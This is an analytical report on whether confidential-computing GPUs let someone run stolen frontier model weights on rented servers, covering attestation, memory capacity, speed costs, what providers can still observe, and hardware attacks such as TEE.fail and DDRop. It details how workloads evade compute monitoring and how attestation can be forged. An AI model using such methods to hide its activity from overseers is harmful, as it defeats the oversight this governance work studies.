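A complete attestation is strong evidence that the chips are genuine, that their protections are on, that they run known firmware, and that the virtual machine started from an image with a particular hash. Someone who has never seen the image can learn from the hash only whether it matches another hash. To connect the hash to what the software does, somebody has to examine the software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats source-code review, outside audits and reproducible builds (which let others build the same image from the source code) as optional extras for high-assurance deployments.

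How the renter delivers the weights determines whether the evidence covers them. NVIDIA's image guide allows the encrypted weights to be part of the image, sit on separate encrypted storage, or arrive over the network after the virtual machine has started. In the first case, a hash of the whole image would cover the weights, but only in encrypted form, so encrypting the same weights with a new key would change the hash. With the other two methods, the image can have the same hash whichever model it later loads.

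An image can be built so that its inference software hashes the decrypted weights file and adds the result to one of the processor's registers before running the model. An outside verifier could rely on this only if it had examined the image, knew that the hashing step could not be skipped, and knew which hash to look for. NVIDIA's procedure keeps records of model files, but for the model owner's benefit. In its *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, a new model file gets a new hash and release policy, and the model owner controls the retirement of old keys.

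Attestation proves integrity, meaning that the machine and its software are what they should be. Even a perfect measurement of the weights would not show whether the renter has a legal right to them, because that depends on how the renter obtained the model, and the hardware has no information about that.

NVIDIA's procedure treats whoever controls the key as entitled to use the weights. This works well as long as the weights leave the developer only in encrypted form. A thief who copied the encrypted file from a customer's disk couldn't run it, because the developer's key service wouldn't release the key. But a thief who took the unencrypted weights from the developer's systems wouldn't need that key. They could encrypt the weights with a new key and set their own conditions for releasing it.

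### After start-up

NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" and notes that it adds no delay to individual requests once the model is running. Kostal and colleagues write that the evidence from attestation reflects the machine's security only at the moment of collection. Their design forbids later hardware changes, such as plugging in a new GPU, and updating the result requires a full new attestation.

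The hardware part of the snapshot should stay accurate for some time. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that nobody can modify the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset, and that a reset would also wipe the weights from the GPU.

The software inside the virtual machine can change much more easily. Suppose a renter starts its machine with a freely published model, passes attestation and shows the result to an inspector. An hour later it deletes that model and downloads a stolen one. The attestation is still a valid record of the start-up, but it gives no information about the model now running. Hourly attestation would help only if the image measured each model it loaded, because otherwise the renter could swap models without changing the measurements.

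Withdrawing permission is also slow to take effect. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model owner disables a key, and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". A copy already running has its key and decrypted weights in memory, so it would probably continue until somebody restarted or stopped the machine.

### An honest developer and a thief

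The table compares a developer protecting its own model on someone else's servers, as NVIDIA intended, with a renter that has stolen the same model.

| Step | Honest developer | Renter with a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | Trains the model | Copies them from the developer |
| Protect the file | Encrypts it with a new key | Encrypts it with a new key |
| Prepare the image | Packages a common inference server and records the image's hash | Packages the same server and records the hash |
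| Set the release rule | This image only, on genuine confidential hardware | The same rule |
| Check the machine | Verifies the certificates, the GPU's 64 records and the processor's report | Verifies the same evidence |
| Release the key | Its own key service sends the key into the virtual machine | Its own key service does the same |
| Run the model | The provider cannot read the weights | The provider cannot read the weights |

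The only difference that matters is in the first row, and it occurs before the procedure begins. If both renters use the same image and fetch the weights after start-up, even the image's hash can be the same. Their reports would still differ in the nonces, temporary keys and chip identifiers, but none of these would help anyone identify the thief.

The thief has a strong reason to check the attestation properly. Without it, the thief could not tell a confidential machine from an imitation, and might give the stolen weights to a provider that could read and report them.

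In both columns, the evidence goes from the hardware to the renter's verifier and key service. The provider receives none of it unless it requires a copy as a condition of service or runs the verifier itself. Google offers a verifier for some of its confidential machines. The customer sends the evidence to this verifier, gets back a token and checks the token against its own policy. Google would then have evidence about the virtual machine, but the customer still decides whether to trust the machine.

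According to the privacy notice for its reference-value service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of the GPU. It could therefore learn that someone had attested a particular chip from a particular address, but not which model the chip went on to run.

### Who holds which role

NVIDIA's trust tables list the parties in a deployment and what each one controls. Three of them decide who can use the weights. The first is the "model provider", NVIDIA's term for the model's owner, not the cloud company.

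| Role | What it controls | What the design keeps from it | Who holds it in the theft case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the guest image and the key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure and stored data | The thief |
| Platform operator | The servers, firmware, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, keys and decrypted memory | The cloud provider |
| Key-release authority | The reference values, the verifier's policy and the key store | Control of the host or virtual machine, by default | The thief, or a service it hires |

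NVIDIA designed this division of roles for separate organisations that do not fully trust one another. A hospital might run a developer's model on its own servers, with each side using attestation to check the other. In an ordinary rental, the customer can fill every role except platform operator. A thief who rents this way writes the release policy, decides which evidence satisfies it and receives the key, and no independent party checks where the weights came from. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs defines the model owner as "usually" the organisation that built or trained the model. That is a fair description of the normal case, but attestation does not check whether it is true.

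The platform operator can still refuse to launch a virtual machine, but it would have to decide without seeing the model. NVIDIA's design also does not guarantee the operator protection from a malicious customer, since the trust document lists a malicious guest image from the model owner among the threats that confidential computing does not address.

NVIDIA's article on zero-trust architecture states more directly that infrastructure providers "can't trust that a model owner or tenant's workload is benign". It names malicious code, attempts to gain higher privileges and attacks on the host as dangers, but does not mention stolen models. The proposed design helps against the named dangers by running each workload in its own small virtual machine, separate from the host's operating system. The article then presents encryption throughout the model's use as the solution to the distrust among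 all the parties. This encryption protects the model's owner from the provider and partly protects customers' data from both, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting a workload it has reason to distrust.

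## Can a frontier-size model run inside the protection?

Confidential computing at first protected one GPU at a time, and a single GPU is almost certainly too small for a stolen frontier model. Newer servers place eight GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine, which is enough for a model with more than a trillion parameters. Well-tuned software runs only a few per cent slower with the protection on.

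### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA first limited each confidential virtual machine to one Hopper GPU. Protected PCIe mode raised the limit to eight, but in August 2025 NVIDIA supported that mode only on air-cooled servers.

NVIDIA now lists up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links on the HGX B200 and HGX B300, its eight-GPU server designs. Customers can already rent such a system from Corvex, a small American cloud company, which announced in March that it had confidential B200 servers in production (Corvex, 2026).

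The next step is to protect a whole rack. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one security domain containing 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. The company announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat, and the cloud firm Lambda promised customers clusters of these racks in the second half of the year. But on 21 October, Super Protocol still listed confidential computing on Vera Rubin as "expected", along with the Confidential Bare Metal product for two existing Blackwell racks, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72. Customers may therefore receive the racks before they can use the protection.

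| System | GPUs in one protected area | Traffic between GPUs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | Available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Available |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Available |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Announced |

### Does a trillion-parameter model fit?

The leading closed developers don't disclose the size of their models, so Mistral Large 4, a public model with 1.05 trillion parameters, can serve as a stand-in. Its weights take up 1.05 TB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. At 4 bits, they take up about 0.53 TB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

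The table subtracts the weights from each system's GPU memory. For the B200, it uses the 183 GB per GPU that Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured as usable in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential mode reserves 0.7 GB of that on each GPU, too little to affect the result. The other rows use advertised capacities, including 288 GB per B300 from Supermicro's *Secure AI* and 20.7 TB per Vera Rubin rack from NVIDIA's data sheet, so the memory actually left would be slightly smaller.

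| System | GPU memory | Left over at 8 bits | Left over at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 183 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Does not fit | 115 GB |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 78 GB | 603 GB |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 414 GB | 939 GB |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 1,254 GB | 1,779 GB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20,700 GB | 19,650 GB | 20,175 GB |

The leftover memory has to hold the working cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token (a word or fragment of a word). In a common design, each token in a conversation adds

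*2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number*

to the cache. The heads are parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones, and the 2 is there because each head stores two lists of numbers per token. Take an invented but plausible model with 60 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and one byte per number. Each token then needs about 0.12 MB, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 12 GB. With the 4-bit weights, eight H100s would have room for nine such conversations at once. With the 8-bit weights, eight B200s would have room for about thirty.

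If a stolen model's size is unknown, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit. Eight B200s could hold about 1.4 trillion parameters at 8 bits or 2.8 trillion at 4 bits, with little room for the cache. Eight B300s could hold roughly 2.2 trillion at 8 bits or 4.4 trillion at 4 bits.

A renter could also avoid confidential GPUs and run the model on CPUs. Confidential virtual machines can have several terabytes of main memory, according to *OTRO* (2026), which is enough to hold the weights, but the model would run slowly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models this way on Intel CPUs. The 70-billion-parameter version was too large for the memory attached to one CPU, and across two it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, their limit for a comfortable reading speed. A trillion-parameter model would be slower still unless it used only a fraction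 of its parameters for each token, as many recent large models do.

### Across several servers

A model too large for one server would have to span several confidential machines. The renter can attest each machine separately and encrypt the traffic between them. This is slow because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second machine's CPU, and then to the second GPU. Chrapek and colleagues report a maximum of 3 GB per second between joined single-GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second without the protection. Encrypting the network traffic can add a further overhead of up to 90%. By comparison, the links between GPUs inside a B300 server carry 1.8 TB per second.

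How much this matters depends on how the renter divides the model. Splitting every layer across servers would be far too slow, because the GPUs would have to exchange results at each layer. The renter can instead give each server a run of consecutive layers, so that only the output of the run's last layer crosses the network. If that output is 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, the server sends 33 KB per token, which takes about 11 microseconds at 3 GB per second. A 100,000-token prompt would require sending 3.3 GB, which takes just over a second.

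Chrapek and colleagues expect the slow connection to hurt the performance of both methods. But the second looks tolerable for a handful of users on this arithmetic, which ignores network delays and encryption overhead. Asad and Grunseid tested only single-server setups. They expect TDISP, the standard for bringing devices inside the protected area, to restore direct transfers eventually, but their system did not yet support it.

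### The cost in speed

The early tests used small models, each running on a single GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three models on an H100 and an H200, with the protection on and off, using prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compressed the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, to 4 bits per parameter so that it would fit on one GPU. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with various batch sizes and prompt lengths.

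Two tests from 2026 come closer to frontier scale. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on an HGX B300 with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, on a B200 server, using the same disks, model files and GPUs in both conditions.

| Study | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 6.9% (8B model), 4.6% (14B), none (70B) |
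| Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | 8.8% (8B), 6.2% (14B), 2.3% (70B) |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | About 3% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which is close to the best case in its own results. In those results, the performance loss averages about 5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3% for prompts of 8,192. Asad and Grunseid's figures also come from a favourable case, with long answers and carefully chosen settings. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%.

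Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and several of Zhu's co-authors work for Phala, which also promotes the technology. Chrapek and colleagues are academics at ETH Zurich, with some support from Intel, but they tested only a small model on one GPU. The low figures for multi-GPU servers therefore come entirely from companies that want customers to use confidential computing. Even so, the studies report their set-ups in detail and broadly agree.

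Badly configured software loses far more. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 with the standard release of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and lost 34% to 39%. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU keeps working, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. After the researchers moved the copying to a separate worker, the loss on another single-GPU model fell below 1% in most tests. Such patches were still in development in mid-2026, but a state able to steal a frontier model could presumably apply them.

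Loading a model is also much slower. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made one H100 switch repeatedly among three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Without the protection, the GPU processed 45% to 70% more requests, mainly because it did not have to encrypt and decrypt the weights at each switch. Someone running a single stolen model faces this delay only at start-up. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at between 3.5 and 10 GB per second. Even at the lower speed, eight GPUs working in parallel would load Mistral Large 4's 8-bit weights in about 40 seconds, not counting the time to fetch and decrypt the file.

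### Why small jobs lose more

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from the encrypted messages around it. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, it sends a command, and Asad and Grunseid found that the average command took 3.5 microseconds without the protection and 15.7 with it. The added time for each generated token is therefore roughly

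*number of commands × 12 microseconds*

The delay per command is the same whether the command starts a small calculation or a large one. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, or about half. The same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 5% to a 45-millisecond step. Larger models and larger batches of requests take longer per step, so they lose a smaller share of their speed.

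Software can also send fewer commands. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs let a program record a sequence of operations and submit it as one unit. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial workload with about 181 commands per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent one by one, but only 4% longer when they were recorded as a single graph.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a second slowdown, which larger batches do not remove. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it reduced link speeds by 10% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the overall slowdown shrank as answers got longer, from 14% for 256-token answers to 1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the traffic and kept 94% of the throughput on that model.

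### Who sells it

The confidential machines that the large clouds are known to offer are too small for a frontier-size model. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues reported that only Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100s in production. The Azure machine they rented had an AMD processor and one H100 with 94 GB of memory. Google's machine, sold only in certain zones, also has one H100. Neither could hold Mistral Large 4, even at 4 bits per weight. Both companies may have added larger machines since then, and *OTRO* reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta are building confidential services for running language models.

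On this evidence, a front company looking for eight confidential GPUs would do better with a smaller provider, such as Corvex, which says it has such servers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes networks through which many independent owners also rent out machines. Most enterprise suppliers in these networks use Intel processors with TDX, often paired with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. The front company could also rent a whole physical server and try to switch on confidential mode itself.

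Using eight confidential GPUs generally means using the entire server. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers (packaged programs that each run in a small protected virtual machine) requires every GPU on the host to belong to the same virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*.

### A few users, millions, or more training

One server could be enough for a government department. Asad and Grunseid's eight confidential B200s ran MiniMax-M2.7 at about 5,700 tokens per second across 128 simultaneous requests, or about 45 for each request, which is faster than people read. A frontier model would probably be slower, since MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. But a few hundred analysts rarely all wait for an answer at once.

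Serving millions of people takes many more servers, but they don't need to share a protected area because each can run a complete copy of the model. If 10,000 people were waiting for answers at once and each server handled 128 of them, the operator would need about 80 servers, or 640 GPUs, and a rental of that size would be much harder to overlook. Large services often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, passing the cache between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode because of the slow connections, so a mass-market service could lose more efficiency than the single-server tests showed.

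Further training is the most demanding case. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slowed training by 10% to 13% for models with 41 to 43 billion parameters, and that each step took 24% longer when they trained the smaller model with 8-bit numbers. Memory is the greater obstacle for a frontier model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the weights, the direction in which to adjust each one, and running averages of past adjustments. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters would therefore need about 16.8 TB, which is more than seven HGX B300 servers can hold. The servers would also have to exchange large amounts of data over the slow route between them.

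A thief who only wanted to adapt the model, for instance to remove its refusals, could leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. This takes far less memory than retraining all the weights and might fit on a single eight-GPU server. Full retraining inside one protected area would require something like a Vera Rubin rack, whose 20.7 TB of memory would leave about 4 TB for the rest of the work.

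## What can the provider still see?

With confidential mode on, a provider still bills the renter, supplies the electricity, and stores and transmits the renter's encrypted data. It still has records of all this but loses most of its readings from inside the server.

| Signal | Provider's view in confidential mode | What it could show about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | As before | Nothing directly |
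| Machine type and GPU-hours | As before | The largest model that would fit, and a ceiling on the computation |
| Power draw | As before, from the provider's own meters | How hard the GPUs work, and often the kind of work |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing, but not contents | Roughly how heavily people use the model |
| Stored files | Size, but not contents | The approximate size of the weights |
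| GPU utilisation and memory use | Only what the renter chooses to share | Nothing reliable |
| GPU performance counters | None | Nothing |

NVIDIA switches off the performance counters in its full confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe CC-DevTools, a developer mode that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available for tuning. The server's management controller still gets general information about a card's health, but their white paper doesn't specify which readings that includes.

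The provider also can't see directly how busy each GPU is. Only the driver inside the renter's virtual machine can access the GPU, so monitoring software has to get utilisation and memory figures through that driver, which the renter controls. The renter could share the figures, but the provider would have to trust them. The provider can still measure power use itself, because it supplies the GPUs' electricity through its own cables.

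### Training or inference?

Workload classification means working out from the outside what kind of job a customer is running. The provider wants to know whether the job is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference.

Power readings help the provider tell training from inference because the two draw power in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs process data and update the model in step, pausing together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive when users send them. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, while the load from inference varies at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres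 in which training peaks left about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with 21% for inference.

Three studies from 2026 tested how well an observer can use these differences, each measuring at a different distance from the chip.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs supply as standard, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. The method adds almost no overhead, but it depends on readings that have not been falsified. In confidential mode the readings come through the renter's driver, so the provider loses the method with the least overhead of the three.

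In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and took five-second recordings as it ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models missing from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the GPU's weight update.

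A provider could fit such a probe without the renter's help. The method should still work in confidential mode because the GPU does the same arithmetic, but the extra delays between commands might change the pattern enough that the classifier would need retraining. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well their result applies to a frontier model spread across eight GPUs.

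*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses power readings from the building's supply and follows the once-a-second rhythm of training as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two readings a second. But the data were simulated, with one job accounting for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. A single rented server would hardly show up on the meter of a large data centre, so the provider would have to meter that server separately. The detector also responds to any other load with a similar rhythm.

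These methods may become less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. A renter may also alter a workload to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% to 87% of training under the hardest disguises.

Even perfect classification of workloads would reveal little about theft, because someone who only wants to use a stolen model runs inference, just as a company with a chatbot does.

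### How much computation?

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a job has performed. The provider can start from its billing records:

*operations = GPUs × seconds × operations per second at full speed × utilisation*

An H100 GPU's top speed at 16-bit precision is roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight of them running for a day could perform at most about 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The provider knows the number of GPUs, their top speed and how long they run, but not their utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the renter's software achieves.

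The share of full speed that GPUs reach varies widely. In the test by Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s produced about 5,700 tokens per second from a model that uses 6 billion parameters for each token. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, so the GPUs were doing about 7 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, not counting the work of reading the prompts. That is less than 1% of full speed, even by the H100's lower figure. The GPUs were busy, but they spent most of their time fetching weights from memory. Well-run training commonly reaches around 40%, so the same bill could cover amounts of computation that differ by a factor of about 50.

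Power readings narrow the range somewhat. But *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW, well below their rated 10.2 kW, and training batch size changed the power draw significantly. A provider would need to know a lot about the software to work out the number of operations from the power draw.

An exact count would still combine the model's size with the amount of use. For inference,

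*operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens*

A model that uses 50 billion parameters to process 100 million tokens performs as many operations as one that uses 5 billion parameters to process a billion tokens.

Compute accounting is better suited to finding large training runs than stolen models. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An eight-GPU server would need about 400 years at full speed to reach that threshold. A thief doesn't need to reach it, because the developer has already trained the model elsewhere.

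### Can traffic identify the model?

Encrypted traffic can reveal which model is running. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges between a user and ten open models. Their classifier used only the size, direction and timing of the data packets, and identified the right model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across the ten. In a test with 20 candidates, accuracy was 92%.

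The method works because a chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them. Models differ in how fast they produce text and how they divide it up, so their answers arrive in bursts of different sizes and at different intervals. Burst sizes alone identified the model in 87% of tests, while the total volume of the answer identified it in 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. A provider would therefore have to record individual packets, because logs of how much data each customer sends would leave out most of this information.

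The provider's task would also be much harder than the one in the study. The researchers had labelled recordings of every candidate model, so the classifier only had to choose from a list. To add a stolen model to the list, a provider would first need recordings of that model's traffic. Customers might also run thousands of unlisted models, public or privately adapted, and the classifier would wrongly match each of them to a listed one.

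The developer could perhaps supply recordings from its own service. But Pouryousef and colleagues stress that the pattern reflects the whole serving system, not just the model. The same weights running under different software on a rented server might not match those recordings. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the observer could separate the exchanges, and the models they used had only about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

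A match might justify a closer look at a customer, but this evidence is too weak to identify a stolen model. The provider also cannot recognise a model from the text of its answers, because the traffic is encrypted.

### What leaks from an H100

The provider can also watch the shared memory that the renter's virtual machine uses to communicate with the GPU. Gu and colleagues examined this traffic on an H100 and found several gaps in the encryption. They reported the gaps to NVIDIA, and later drivers may have closed some.

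| What the host can observe | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted headers on management commands | When the driver sends a command, and sometimes which type |
| The time taken by small control transfers | Whether a transfer was large (4,096 bytes) or small (256 bytes or less) |
| Unencrypted commands to wipe freed GPU memory | When the renter frees memory, and probably how much |
| A pointer into the log of memory faults | That a fault has occurred |

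The first gap is in the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable, including a sequence number and the number of elements in the message. When a message has more than one element, the host can use that number to identify the type of command with high accuracy. It could follow the GPU's management activity this way, but it would learn little about the model's size or design.

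The timing leak lets an observer who sees only the delay guess only whether a transfer is large or small. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers to and from the same control processor, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of sending a message made up most of that time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The experiment did not cover the uploading of weights, which normally takes another route, so it doesn't show how to work out a model's size from delays.

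The wiping commands are more promising for estimating the model's size. When the renter frees a large block of GPU memory, the driver divides it into chunks and sends a separate command to wipe each one. It signs these commands, which prevents tampering, but does not encrypt them. A host could probably add up the chunk sizes when a renter unloads a model. This is an inference from the design, and Gu and colleagues do not report trying it.

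A provider can estimate the model's size more simply by counting the bytes that pass through shared memory. The weights enter the GPU as encrypted bulk copies, and encryption hardly changes the length of the data, so the count would roughly equal the size of the stored file.

The model's design, such as its number of layers, would be harder for the provider to discover. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by recording memory and PCIe traffic on unprotected machines, and that encryption makes this more difficult. The timing of the encrypted commands sent to the GPU may still reveal some information. A model with more layers generally needs more commands per token, so a host that could count them might be able to roughly estimate the number of layers. Gu and colleagues could not determine whether this is possible, because NVIDIA's software for submitting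 these commands is closed.

Even if the provider learned a model's full design, it could not tell from that alone whose model it was, because many models share a design and differ only in their weights. These include all adapted versions of the same public model.

### A terabyte and eight busy GPUs

Suppose a new customer uploads a 1 TB encrypted file, rents a confidential server with eight B200s, and keeps it busy all day. The provider can reasonably guess that the file contains a large AI model. At one byte per parameter, it would hold about a trillion parameters, which would fit on the server and leave memory for users' conversations. If the server's power draw rises and falls irregularly with network traffic, the customer is probably running inference.

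All of this fits a stolen model. It fits a public model of the same size equally well, because the file would be as long, the server would need as much memory, and the GPUs would work as hard. The provider's position can be written as a rule for updating odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if stolen ÷ chance of the evidence if public)*

The two probabilities are the same, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Watching the server for another month would not help, because the new readings would also fit both explanations.

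The readings are more useful for checking what a customer has claimed. They would cast doubt on a company's claim to be hosting a small translation model, but not on a claim to be running a large public model, even if that claim were false.

### One thief among a thousand renters

A provider might still try to flag suspicious customers using everything it can see, including account details. It could look for a recently founded company that pays in an unusual way, uploads a very large amount of data and keeps eight GPUs constantly busy, but many honest start-ups would also match that description.

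The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 customers rent confidential GPUs and one is running a stolen model. The alarm catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers, which is probably better than any real alarm of this kind could do.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Honest renters | about 50 | about 949 | 999 |

The chance that a flagged customer is the thief is

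*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8%*

Even with a small error rate, most alarms would be false because honest customers greatly outnumber thieves. For a flagged customer to have an even chance of being the thief, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, or fewer than one honest customer in 1,000.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a provider that acted on every alert would respond to nearly three false alarms a day from one building. The researchers therefore also tested a stricter rule that combines a whole day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That would be low enough for many purposes, but their detector identifies training, and no comparable signal distinguishes stolen weights from public ones.

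The provider cannot look inside confidential machines to clear the 50 honest customers, so it would have to question all of them, cut them all off, or drop the matter.

An alarm is much more useful when other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that the thief is one of ten particular customers. The same alarm would then wrongly flag an average of 0.45 honest customers, and a flagged customer would be the thief about two times in three. Telemetry could show which of the ten were running a workload of the right size in the right way, but investigators would need other evidence that the model was stolen.

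## Who could still get at the model?

To prove that a model is stolen, someone has to get past the hardware protection and reach the weights. A cloud provider might reach them by tampering with the server, exploiting a flaw in the processor, or getting help from the chip's manufacturer. The renter's own software might also leak them by mistake.

### Physical access to the server

Intel and AMD do not promise to keep out an attacker who can open the server. NVIDIA's documents are less consistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that interposers (small circuit boards that fit between a component and its socket) on memory and PCIe connections "cannot leak data or code", but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks of any kind among the threats that confidential computing does not cover.

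Since September 2025, academic teams have published four attacks that use an interposer on the server's main memory. The costs of the first two come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

| Attack | Made public | Protection defeated | Memory | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 |
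| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail and DDRop matter more here because they work on newer servers with DDR5 memory and defeat TDX, one of the two processor technologies that confidential GPUs rely on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also broke the protection on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but this team built its own from second-hand parts.

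These attacks are possible because Intel and AMD left out some safeguards so that they could encrypt very large memories. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeats. The processor also cannot check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version.

TEE.fail undermines GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports describing confidential virtual machines that did not exist. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection. This worked because the software that is supposed to link the processor and GPU reports is verified through the processor report, which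 they had forged.

A provider could deceive a thief by tampering with one server, extracting its attestation key, and using that key to make an ordinary machine look confidential. The thief's key service would accept the forged evidence and send the machine the key that decrypts the weights.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) also attacked a confidential virtual machine that was already running on an Intel server. They switched it into debug mode, read its memory and restored the original setting, without changing its attestation status. A stronger memory-protection mode on some Intel processors blocks this, but an attacker could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The effects on AMD are more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

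The provider would need to install the interposer before the rental starts, because technicians normally have to switch a server off to change its memory. Doing that during the rental would erase the decrypted weights and might alarm the renter. Installation takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

None of the four attacks reads the GPU's own memory, but a provider probably wouldn't need to read it. The weights and their decryption key both pass through the virtual machine's memory, and a provider that already stores the encrypted file would need only the key.

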